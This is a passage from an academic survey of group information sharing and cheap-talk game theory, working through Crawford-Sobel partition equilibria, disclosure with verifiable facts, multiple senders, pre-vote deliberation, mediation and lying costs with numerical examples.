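Competition also affects people who cannot withhold anything. In *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, Toma, Gilles and Butera asked 80 students to solve the accident case alone, using their own clues and those of two imaginary fellow inspectors. Some imagined that success would earn all three a promotion, others that only one would be promoted. When the colleagues preferred other suspects, 14 of 20 students kept their wrong first choice under competition, compared with 4 of 20 under cooperation. When the students knew nothing about their colleagues'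 preferences, 7 kept it under competition and 6 under cooperation. People seem to defend a first choice most strongly when a rival disagrees with it.

A competitor can also lie. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, designed an "information pooling game" that combines the usual division of facts with a public-good dilemma, where everyone gains if all contribute but each person is tempted to hold back. They found that whether people reveal, conceal or falsify a fact depends on their social motives, who else has the fact and how important it is. *Information sharing as strategic behaviour* describes one tactic in this game, sharing several unimportant facts while withholding the important private one. Someone who does this can look generous in a simple count of disclosures.

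### How the explanations fit together

Most of the explanations affect both what people say and what they do with what they hear.

| Explanation | How a private fact goes unsaid | How it goes unused |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only one person can mention it | No effect |
| Memory | The holder forgets it | The holder gets it wrong and nobody can correct her |
| Bargaining | The group agrees before it comes up | Members combine opinions instead of revising them |
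| Biased evaluation | Its holder would rather discuss facts that fit her preference | It seems weak to anyone whose preference it contradicts |
| Social validation | Shared facts get a better reception | It seems less reliable because nobody can confirm it |
| Competition | The holder conceals or falsifies it | Members defend their first choice against rivals |

Researchers therefore can't identify the cause from a low disclosure rate or from a wrong decision after full disclosure. The experiments separate the causes by removing them one at a time. Participants with information sheets don't need to remember their facts, those given a list of everyone's facts don't need conversation to learn them, and those with a common goal have no reason to hide them.

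Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. In Lightle and colleagues' rounds with information sheets, about 90% of members began with a wrong preference, yet every group found the right candidate. In Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of people recovered from a misleading first list, although they had all the facts in writing. The results probably differ because Lightle and colleagues fixed the value of every fact in dollars. Their students could add up the total, which left little room for biased evaluation, while Faulmüller and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves how much it matters that a professor is helpful or dislikes interruptions. The students with sheets had also already played three rounds and had a checklist in front of them, which may have helped.

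Faulmüller and colleagues estimated how much of the failure biased evaluation could cause on its own. Suppose a group of three discloses everything and each member then has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, as in their experiment with lists. If the group decides by majority, at least two members must be right:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

If instead one member who sees the answer can always convince the others, which psychologists call *truth wins*, the group fails only when all three are wrong:

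1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Real groups succeeded 7% of the time, and groups with the full profile always did. Under majority rule, biased evaluation alone would lower success from 100% to 16%, and problems in the discussion would account for the other 9 percentage points. Under truth wins, biased evaluation would lower success to 58%, and problems in the discussion would account for the other 51 points. A choice among job candidates probably falls between the two rules, since one member can point to neglected facts but can't prove that they outweigh the rest.

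These estimates rest on only four correct answers from sixteen people. With six correct answers, the truth-wins figure would have been 76%. The losses also multiply rather than add. If a group hears 30% of its private facts and gives proper weight to half of those, 15% of its private facts get proper weight. Full disclosure alone would raise that to 50%, and unbiased listening alone to 30%.

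## How much can be said when interests differ?

Toma and Butera found that competitors hold back facts, but their experiments don't show how much a careful listener could still learn from someone who wants a different decision. Crawford and Sobel worked out an exact answer for cheap talk.

Take Sobel's official and decision-maker again. Suppose the budget that suits the decision-maker is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the official always wants 5 more. Only the official knows the number. Dividing everything by 100 puts the number, called the *state* and written w, between 0 and 1, and makes the bias b equal to 1/20. The official sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses a budget, a. Their losses are:

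- decision-maker (receiver): (a − w)²
- official (sender): (a − w − b)²

The decision-maker loses nothing if a equals w, and the official loses nothing if a equals w + b. Each party's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10. Both parties know b, know how likely each state is, and reason without mistakes.

Economists call this the uniform-quadratic version of the model. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, note that many applications have relied on it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use it as a yardstick for language models.

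### Why the official can't just give the number

Suppose the decision-maker believes whatever figure she hears. When the right budget is 50, the official says 55 and gets what he wants. Once she learns to subtract 5, he does best to say 60, and if she subtracts 10, he does best to say 65. They never reach a figure at which both are content to stop.

A different language wouldn't help, because under any code that let the decision-maker work out w exactly, she would set a equal to w. The official could then get his ideal action, w + b, by sending the message for state w + b, unless w was within b of the highest possible state. Complete disclosure is therefore an equilibrium of this model if and only if b is zero, as *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) also notes.

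### Why vaguer messages can work

When the official can report exact figures, he can always claim slightly more than the truth. If he can say only "low" or "high", even his smallest lie is a large one, and it may get him much more than he wants.

The decision-maker must choose a budget for each word she might hear. With squared losses, her best choice is the average of the states in which she would hear it. All states are equally likely, so the average over an interval is its midpoint.

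Suppose the decision-maker takes "low" to mean below 0.5 and "high" to mean above it, and so sets budgets of 0.25 and 0.75. An official whose state is 0.48 wants 0.53, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he says "high". Every official with a state above 0.45 does the same. Once she realises this, she lowers her budgets to 0.225 and 0.725, and then officials with states down to 0.425 say "high". The boundary keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps and settles at 0.4, where "low" brings a budget of 0.2 and "high" brings 0.7. An official whose state is 0.4 wants 0.45, which is equally far from both.

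The same reasoning works for any number of messages. Let N messages divide the states into intervals at the boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. An official whose state is exactly at the boundary t_i must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. Otherwise officials just to one side of the boundary would prefer the other message. His ideal budget, t_i + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

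t_i + b = ½ [ (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, up to L + 4b(N − 1). They must add up to 1:

NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so L = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

Interval lengths must be positive, so an equilibrium can have N intervals only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest such N is the maximum number of intervals in any equilibrium. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so babbling is the only equilibrium once b reaches 1/4. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) states the same rule as thresholds, with the maximum falling from N + 1 intervals to N when b reaches 1/(2N(N + 1)).

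An equilibrium of this kind is a *partition equilibrium*, in which the message reveals only the interval that contains the state.

### The official with a bias of 1/20

With b = 1/20, the quantity 2bN(N − 1) is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and each of the others is 4b = 1/5 longer than the one below it.

| What the official in effect says | States | Length | Budget he gets |
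|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "Middling" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 1/3 | 3/10 |
| "High" | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

To check the boundary at 7/15, take an official whose state is exactly there. He wants 7/15 + 1/20 = 31/60. Saying "middling" leads to 18/60 and saying "high" leads to 44/60, both 13/60 away from what he wants.

Officials inside an interval have no reason to lie. On the original scale, an official who knows that the right budget is 40 wants 45. He would like to exaggerate slightly, but no message lets him do that. "Middling" gets him 30, which is 15 too little, and "high" would get him 73.3, which is more than 28 too much.

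The intervals widen toward the top because the official is biased upward. When he says the need is low, he speaks against his own interest, so the decision-maker can infer the need fairly precisely. Many officials would like her to think the need is high, so a claim of high need can only be vague.

The words themselves don't have to be vague. Instead of saying "high", the official could name a random figure from 46.7 to 100, such as 81.4. The statement would almost always be literally false, but the decision-maker would learn exactly as much from it as from the word "high", as long as she treats every figure in that interval alike.

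### What both sides lose

Within an interval of length L, the average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the decision-maker's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12:

[(2/15)³ + (1/3)³ + (8/15)³]/12 ≈ 0.0159

Under babbling, she always sets the budget at the midpoint of the whole range, and her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Three rough messages remove about 81% of that loss. Her typical error, the square root of the expected loss, falls from about 29 points on the 100-point scale to about 13, which is still large for a disagreement of 5 points.

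The official's loss expands as follows:

(a − w − b)² = (a − w)² − 2b(a − w) + b²

The middle term averages zero because the decision-maker sets each budget at the average of the states it has to serve. The official's expected loss is therefore always hers plus b². He never misleads her on average, and the imprecision raises his expected loss by as much as it raises hers.

| b = 1/20 | Boundaries | Decision-maker's expected loss | Official's expected loss |
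|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | none | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.4 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Complete disclosure (not an equilibrium) | every state | 0 | 0.0025 |

If the official could commit to telling the truth before learning the state, he would, since his expected loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025. But a promise he isn't bound to keep is just more cheap talk. Once he knows that the right budget is 50 and that the decision-maker will believe him, he gains by saying 55. She can foresee this, so his messages remain vague, though neither of them wanted that. She would even do better to let him set the budget, because he would choose w + b and she would lose only b² = 0.0025.

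In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) find similar inefficiency in a different setting, where the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender ranks them the same way in every state. Under mild assumptions, whenever talk affects what the receiver does, some other way of matching actions to states would make at least one party better off without hurting the other. They too compare the result with every feasible outcome, including ones the parties could not sustain.

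More information is lost as the bias grows. The table covers the four positive biases in the benchmark of Hasani Balyani and colleagues, and the bias at which communication stops.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
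| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The number of intervals can be a misleading measure of how much the sender communicates. At b = 0.04 there are four intervals, but the lowest covers only 1% of the states, so the receiver almost always hears one of the other three messages.

A sender may be biased because he wants a bigger budget, but in *Truth and Deception* (2026) the bias comes from wanting the receiver to think as well of something as possible. The sender also dislikes making her believe anything different from what he expects. If his payoff is P − (e/2)(P − w)², where P is the receiver's estimate, w is his own, and e measures his dislike of deceiving her, then he most prefers that her estimate be w + 1/e, so he behaves like a sender with a bias of 1/e. With states spread evenly from 0 to 1, she can learn something from him only if e exceeds 4.

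### The general theorem

Crawford and Sobel's theorem applies far beyond the case of evenly spread states and squared losses. In Chen and colleagues' version, the number of different actions the receiver can take in an equilibrium has a maximum, N*. For every whole number from 1 to N*, at least one equilibrium has exactly that many actions. Every equilibrium has the same outcome as some partition of the states into intervals. The theorem requires a few assumptions about preferences, each of which serves a different purpose.

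Each party has a single favourite action in every state, and its payoff falls more and more steeply as the action moves away from that favourite. The receiver therefore has exactly one best response to whatever she believes, and never needs to choose at random.

Both parties want a higher action when the state is higher. If an official prefers a budget of 0.7 to 0.3, so does every official who observes a higher state. The states that lead to a given action therefore form an unbroken interval. Without this assumption, officials who observe the lowest and highest states might send one message and those who observe states in the middle another.

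The sender wants a higher action than the receiver in every state, which keeps the number of messages finite. In the quadratic case, for any two neighbouring equilibrium actions, there is a state w in which the sender is indifferent between them. The sender chooses the lower action only in states at or below w, so that action can't exceed w. The sender's ideal action in state w is w + b, which lies halfway between the two, so the higher action must be at least w + 2b. Any two equilibrium actions are therefore at least 2b apart, and only finitely many fit into the range.

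The limit on the number of messages can disappear if the sender's bias changes direction with the state. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) studies a sender who wants more than the receiver when the state is high, less when it is low, and exactly the same at some point in between. This model has equilibria with any finite number of messages, and one with infinitely many.

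Crawford and Sobel also assume that the state can take any value in a range. Chen and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias below 1/4, in which complete disclosure is an equilibrium. An official in state 0 would like slightly more than 0, but the smallest lie would bring him 1/2, which is too much. Many private facts in teams also have only a few possible values. The fire in Li and colleagues' evacuation problem either blocks the truck or doesn't, and a holder with slightly different priorities might have nothing to gain by misreporting it. So a small conflict of interest always makes reports of a quantity vaguer, but may do no harm to a yes-or-no report.

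Crawford and Sobel's theorem that partition equilibria exist still holds, but their original argument for it contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, identified these statements, gave a counterexample to them and supplied a correct version.

### Choosing among the equilibria

A bias of 1/20 allows three equilibria, and the theory predicts little without a way to choose among them. Chen and colleagues describe a *monotonicity condition* that ensures there is only one equilibrium for each number of intervals. The condition holds if, for any two sequences of boundaries that start from zero and satisfy the indifference rule, the one with the longer first interval also has all its later boundaries further up. The uniform-quadratic model meets this condition, since the length of the first interval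 determines the lengths of all the others. Under this condition, both parties' expected payoffs also rise with the number of intervals.

Crawford and Sobel showed that both parties would therefore choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could choose before the official learned the state. Chen and colleagues do not find this convincing as a prediction, because the official already knows the state when he speaks. If the right budget is 45, he wants 50. He gets exactly 50 with babbling but only 30 with three intervals, so he prefers babbling.

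The equilibrium with the most intervals is usually called the "most informative", which is also slightly wrong. At b = 1/20, a decision-maker with two messages can tell a state of 0.38 from one of 0.42, because the boundary lies at 0.4. With three messages she can't, because both states fall in the middle interval. The three-message equilibrium is better on average, but it doesn't convey all the information that the two-message one does.

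Economists who study costly signals, such as years of education, usually rule out implausible equilibria by asking what the receiver would infer from a signal that no one sends in equilibrium. This method doesn't work for cheap talk, because messages don't directly affect payoffs. Senders can therefore randomize so that every message is sometimes used, without changing the outcome, and no message is unexpected.

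Farrell proposed instead that some messages always remain unused, and that a receiver should believe a new one if exactly the senders it describes would gain from her believing it. In the three-interval equilibrium, an official could announce that his state is above 0.756. If the decision-maker believed him, she would set the budget at about 0.878, which only officials whose state is above 0.756 would prefer to the 0.733 they get for "high". The announcement is therefore credible by Farrell's test, and the equilibrium fails. When the uniform-quadratic model has more than one equilibrium, all of them fail, so the test cannot select among them.

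Chen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement called *no incentive to separate* (NITS), under which the sender in the lowest state must do at least as well in the equilibrium as he would if the receiver knew his state. With b = 1/20, the official in state 0 wants 0.05, but the decision-maker would give him 0 if she knew his state. Babbling gives him 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.2. Both are further from 0.05 than 0 is, so he would rather she knew his state, and both equilibria fail. The three-interval equilibrium gives him 0.067, which is closer, so it passes.

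This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The official in state 0 gets L/2, half the length of the lowest interval, and prefers that to 0 as long as L is at most 4b. Substituting the formula for L gives 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1, which holds exactly when no equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists. So only the equilibrium with the most intervals can pass. Chen and colleagues prove the same for every case that satisfies the monotonicity condition.

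The NITS requirement is plausible because officials usually want to seem to have higher needs than they do, so there is seldom a reason to doubt one who says his need is as low as it could be. Chen and colleagues also show that the requirement emerges from either of two small changes to the theory. In the first, there is a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and that the receiver takes every message at face value. In the second, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As the chance or the loss shrinks to zero, the equilibria that remain all satisfy NITS, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. The result for the second change also requires that the receiver never answer a higher message with a lower action.

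The result depends partly on these provisos. Chen and colleagues note that when states, messages and actions are finite in number, dropping the restriction on messages means that any equilibrium can again be obtained as a limit of games with a few honest senders and trusting receivers. In their three-state example, NITS rules out babbling but allows both complete disclosure and an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only the lowest state.

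NITS also requires a lowest state that nobody wants to imitate. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, points out that in many games no state obviously qualifies. Zeng's criterion applies more widely, but does not single out the most informative equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, arrive at a single informative equilibrium in a different way. They allow only strategies in which higher states go with higher messages. If each party then keeps adjusting to the other, as the official and the decision-maker did when their boundary moved from 0.5 to 0.4, the process converges on that equilibrium. This again assumes that messages already have a natural order. Messages in a shared language usually have such an order, so the most informative equilibrium is a reasonable benchmark for people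 who share a language, though rationality alone does not guarantee it.

### When nobody has a reason to mislead

If b is zero, complete disclosure is an equilibrium, as it was when Sally wanted the job that suited her, but there are many others. The rule that each interval is 4b longer than the last then makes all intervals equal, and there can be any number of them. Two parties who want exactly the same thing could settle on "low" and "high" with a boundary at 0.5, which gives the decision-maker an expected loss of 1/48, or about 0.021. With ten equal intervals the loss would be about 0.0008, and with babbling it would be 0.0833. In each case neither party can reduce the loss alone. For example, if she responds only to "low" and "high", he gains nothing by being more exact.

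As with Sally and Rayco, babbling is implausible between two people who share a language. Zeng's criterion likewise selects disclosure over babbling in a similar two-state case, the "I Will Tell You" game.

A shared goal helps less when the parties have no settled way of interpreting each other's messages. In another of Zeng's examples, where interests are perfectly aligned, the sender can choose between a message that earns him 0.1 and one that earns him 1 if the receiver interprets it correctly. The second message could stand for either of two states, and she cannot tell which. Zeng argues that both parties may sensibly avoid it and settle for 0.1, although a brief explanation beforehand would have earned them 1 in either state.

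Stasser and Titus's students, by contrast, spoke the same language, had no evident reason to deceive one another, and could have said "he has a strength that isn't on your sheet". A conflict of interest therefore cannot by itself explain why their groups failed, and the theory of cheap talk can explain it only if members expected the others to ignore whatever they said. Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out most of what seems to have gone wrong in those groups. Its sender knows the state, forgets nothing and knows that the receiver lacks the information, and its receiver gives every message its proper weight.

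The bias b is the disagreement that would remain if both parties knew everything. X prefers A before the meeting because she is missing information. Hearing b3 and b4 would correct her preference, and she would choose B if she knew all seven facts, so she has no bias toward A in the model's sense. If her department stood to run the project under A, she would still want A after hearing all seven facts, and no amount of discussion would reduce her b to zero.

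## Do checkable facts, more speakers or more talk allow fuller disclosure?

Even if talk can't remove X's bias, she might still disclose b2 in a different kind of discussion. The Crawford-Sobel model has one informed sender, one message and no way to check it. Economists have since relaxed each of these restrictions.

### Facts that can be checked

Suppose a seller knows whether his product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and can prove it. The buyer thinks the four levels are equally likely and pays whatever she estimates the quality to be. The seller can say nothing, but he can't make a false claim.

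If the buyer assumes that a silent seller has average quality, she pays 2.5. A seller with quality 3 or 4 then does better by proving it. Once they do, a silent seller must have quality 1 or 2, so the buyer pays only 1.5 and a seller with quality 2 also does better by proving it. Only a seller with quality 1 stays silent, and the buyer can infer that quality from the silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out this argument, which economists call *unravelling*.

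Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman can always disclose everything, so his equilibrium report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average. Since her estimates are never too low, none can be too high, so they must equal the truth in every case.

The seller in this example always wants the highest price, so his cheap talk would reveal nothing. Checkable facts also remove the babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are uninformative and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them. A buyer who sees proof of quality 4 would do worse by ignoring it.

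Milgrom points out that the argument requires the buyer to be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which she usually can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors don't know whether a manager has such information.

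Let the seller have no evidence with probability 1/2, whatever the quality. The average quality of sellers without evidence is 2.5. If those with proof of quality 1 or 2 hide it among them, the buyer's estimate after silence is

(1/2 × 2.5 + 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 2) / (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 2.17

A seller who can prove his quality is 2 keeps quiet because disclosing would get him only 2. A seller with quality 3 still gains by disclosing, so unravelling stops halfway.

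| Chance that the seller has no evidence | Qualities that sellers hide | Buyer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 2.17 |
| 9/10 | 1 and 2 | 2.45 |

Sellers hide quality 2 whenever the chance that they have no evidence exceeds one third. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that disclosure is only partial when investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one with bad news. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller can pass off a failed test as inconclusive because his test occasionally gives no result.

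In a hidden profile, too, nobody knows who holds which facts. If Y and Z knew that X held exactly one private fact and wanted A, they could infer from her silence that the fact favours B. But if X is as likely as not to hold no private fact, and any fact she does hold is equally likely to favour either option, her silence means there is only a one-in-three chance that she is hiding a fact that favours B. That chance would be enough to decide an exact tie in B's favour, but not to outweigh a single known fact for A.

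Forgetting gives the same cover to someone who withholds information, because a colleague who never mentions a report may not remember it. Being able to prove their facts would also have made little difference to Stasser and Titus's students, because unravelling works only if people find silence suspicious, and the students had no reason to.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of information, a limit similar to the shortage of time in most meetings. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is more favourable than the least favourable one she heard. She isn't misled, but she doesn't learn what the rest are.

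### Two speakers who know the same thing

When the receiver can't check a statement, she may be able to compare it with someone else's. Suppose two officials both know the right budget, and each wants 5 more than the receiver does. They report at the same time, and she adopts the lower figure. If either official tells the truth, the other gains nothing by lying, because exaggerating wouldn't raise the budget and he doesn't want to lower it.

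Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, finds two weaknesses in this arrangement. The officials could agree beforehand to add 5 to the true figure, since both would gain and neither would want to back out. Honesty also depends on the officials never making mistakes. If each occasionally misreads the budget as some random figure, reports of 50 and 60 mean one of them is probably wrong. The decision-maker can't tell which, so her best estimate is about 55. An official who knows the right figure is 50 can then say 60 and get the 55 he wants. Battaglini proves that when officials disagree with the decision-maker about a single quantity, no equilibrium in which both report the truth survives such mistakes, however rare they are.

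Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), let two experts speak one after the other and find no equilibrium in which they reveal everything. A second expert doesn't help if he is biased in the same direction as the first, but always helps if he has the opposite bias. In that case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may lead to full disclosure.

Opposed experts are hard to judge when they report simultaneously. For example, one official wants a budget 5 higher than the decision-maker does and reports that the right figure is 56, while another wants a budget 5 lower and reports 50. If the right figure is 50, the first official is exaggerating and would gain from any budget between 50 and 60. If it is 56, the second is understating and would gain from any budget between 46 and 56. To deter both lies, the decision-maker has to set a budget of at most 46 or at least 60, even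 though the officials reported 50 and 56. Such responses can support full revelation if the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible budgets, but Battaglini doesn't consider them plausible.

Consulting several speakers is more promising when the decision involves more than one quantity. Suppose a decision-maker must set a staff budget and an equipment budget. One official wants more staff than she does but agrees with her about equipment, and the other wants more equipment but agrees with her about staff. If she asks each official only about the budget on which he agrees with her, neither can influence the budget he wants to increase, so neither has a reason to lie.

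The biases need not be so neatly separated. An official who wants 3 more for staff and 1 more for equipment would refuse to add 1 to staff by taking 3 from equipment, or to make the reverse trade. He therefore agrees with the decision-maker on questions about that trade-off. As long as the two officials' biases do not lie along the same line, she can find such a question for each of them, and the two answers together determine both budgets. Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest. With squared losses, this equilibrium still holds when officials make rare mistakes or try to collude.

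The method can require getting information from unlikely sources. Battaglini's motivating case is the 1977 debate on the American Clean Air Act, in which environmentalists spoke about health and the car industry spoke about jobs. Under his construction, taken literally, Congress would ask the car industry about health and the environmentalists about jobs.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, object that real quantities have limits. Their policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. She asks the analyst who favours education about military spending, and the one who favours the military about education. If they answer 50% and 60%, the total exceeds her budget. She needs a response that neither analyst would provoke on purpose, but if their biases are large and point in dissimilar directions, some contradictions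 have no such response. Small biases still allow full revelation. But if the policymaker must also react smoothly to reports that nearly agree, even small biases can prevent it.

All of these schemes need two people who know the same thing. In a hidden profile only X knows b2, so Y and Z have nothing to check her account against. Comparison works best for shared facts, which the team needs least help with.

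### Talking before a vote

Committee members send messages to one another and then vote, so each is both sender and receiver. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that jurors who would all want the same verdict if they knew everything can report honestly in a straw poll, in which case the voting rule makes no difference.

It does matter when members may want different things. Suppose X, Y and Z each hold one private fact, equally likely to favour or oppose a change from A to B. X wants B if at least two of the three facts favour it. She doesn't know whether Y and Z are both eager, needing only one favourable fact, or both cautious, needing all three. Her own fact opposes B, but she is considering claiming that it favours B. If Y and Z tell the truth, the lie changes their votes in only two cases.

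| Y and Z are | Their own facts | X wants | Result if X is honest | Result if X lies, majority rule | Result if X lies, B needs unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | Both oppose B | A | A | B | A, because X votes against B |
| Cautious | Both favour B | B | A | B | B |

Under majority rule, the lie is as likely to hurt X as to help her. She also considers it worse to choose B when no facts favour it than to reject B when two do, so she does best to tell the truth. Under unanimity, she can lie and then veto B if the others support it when she doesn't want it. Saying that her fact favours B can't hurt her, so the others learn nothing when she says it.

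Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, prove a general version of this result. Debate under unanimity can reveal everything only if all members know that they always want the same thing. Whenever debate can reveal everything under unanimity, it can also do so under any other voting rule. Requiring unanimity can give members less reason to be candid, even though it may seem to make them listen to one another.

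### Longer conversations and go-betweens

An official whose preferred choice is 25 points higher than the decision-maker's, on the scale from 0 to 100, can tell her nothing by cheap talk. A neutral go-between can help by sometimes passing on the wrong message. The official tells the go-between "low" or "high". The go-between passes on every "low" unchanged, but changes one "high" in three to "low".

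The decision-maker hears "high" only when the need is above 25, and sets the budget at 62.5. She hears "low" from every official with a need below 25 and from a third of the others, so she sets it at 37.5. An official whose need is exactly 25 wants 50, halfway between the two budgets. Officials with lower needs therefore prefer to say "low", and those with higher needs prefer to say "high". Without the noise, an official who admitted to a low need would get too little to make the admission worthwhile. The noise reduces the decision-maker's expected loss from 0.0833 to 0.0677, in the units used earlier.

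In *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the lowest expected loss any mediator can achieve for the receiver in the uniform-quadratic model is b(1 − b)/3, for biases b up to 1/2.

| Bias b | Loss with the best single message | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
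| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

The gain from a mediator varies unevenly with the bias b because it equals (bN − 1/(2N))²/3, where N is the number of intervals in the best equilibrium without a mediator. The gain is zero at b = 1/8 with two intervals and at b = 1/18 with three, and it is small whenever the bias is small.

Two people can sometimes create the noise themselves. If only the official speaks, extra rounds add nothing, since he could have said it all at once. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The Art of Conversation*, let the uninformed party speak too. Both name numbers simultaneously, and the combination determines how the conversation continues, so neither can control the outcome. Her numbers contain no information about the budget, but the shared randomness allows more informative equilibria than a single message does. Goltsman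 and colleagues find that direct conversation does as well as mediation only when the conflict is small.

The drawback of noise is that, with squared losses, both parties would prefer the average of two budgets to a gamble between them. Arieli and colleagues likewise find that cheap-talk outcomes involving randomisation are inefficient, except in special cases. Noise would only harm a team with a common goal, although a second round of talk may still help if it lets someone ask a question.

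### When lying costs something

People often face a penalty for making a false statement, such as a fine or a bad conscience. *Truth and Deception* separates the penalty for *lying*, which grows with the distance between the report and its literal truth, from the penalty for deceiving the receiver. In its model, the sender must use words that fit the facts imperfectly, much as grades imperfectly reflect a job applicant's ability. Full revelation is impossible when lying carries no penalty, but communication comes close to it when the penalty is tiny.

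Suppose that in the model the sender knows the state exactly, the error in the language has the same variance as the state, and the deception cost has a weight of 1. Raising the receiver's estimate by one standard deviation is worth 1 to the sender.

| Weight on lying | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations | Share of the state's variation that the receiver learns | Sender's expected cost of lying |
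|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 99.99% | 49 |

When the penalty for a given lie is small, the sender exaggerates enormously, but the receiver can predict the amount and subtract it. The sender also feels free to depart from the literal wording where it fits the facts badly, so his report contains almost none of the error in the language. His total penalty is large, and *Truth and Deception* suggests that he would probably refuse to report if he could.

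The result also requires a reporting scale with no maximum. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) summarises an earlier model by Kartik in which reports have a maximum. Senders with low states can then send distinguishable reports, but those with high states cluster at the top of the scale. Limited room to exaggerate may also explain why Chen and colleagues' equilibria return to partitions as the cost of lying shrinks. Lying costs thus weaken the conclusion that every message must be vague, but they don't make exact reports easy to obtain.

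In Bertomeu's own model, the sender incurs a penalty for departing from a private reference point, such as the output of a valuation model that the receiver can't see. When the penalty is small, the sender again exaggerates heavily, which brings the reports close to full revelation. But when the parties' interests are close enough, both prefer cheap talk alone to cheap talk plus penalized numerical reports, because the private reference point introduces more error than the numbers remove. A team with nearly common goals may therefore lose information by tying its members' statements to formal scores.

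### When speaking and listening take effort

Team members with no disagreement can still communicate too little. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005) models communication as joint work. The speaker must make the message clear, the listener must try to understand it, and effort by one is of little use without effort by the other.

Let x be the speaker's effort and y the listener's, both between 0 and 1, and let xy be the probability that a fact gets across. If the fact is worth 0.8 to each, each one's expected payoff is 0.8xy minus half the square of her own effort. The speaker's best effort is then 0.8y and the listener's is 0.8x. Because each does best by making less effort than the other, the only equilibrium is no effort by either. Full effort by both would give each a payoff of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but each weighs the whole burden of her own effort against only her own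 share of the benefit.

For a fact worth 1.5 to each side, full effort by both is an equilibrium, but so is no effort by either. A member who expects nobody to listen won't bother to explain, and colleagues who expect a poor explanation won't listen. The no-effort equilibrium resembles babbling between people with a common goal, but it is more plausible because here it takes effort to test whether the other side would respond.

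Limited attention also affects which facts people discuss. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) studies two people who agree on the ideal decision but not on which errors matter most. A manager knows the right budgets for two products, and the owner has time to understand only one figure. The owner cares mostly about the first product, while the manager cares more about getting the total right than about the split.

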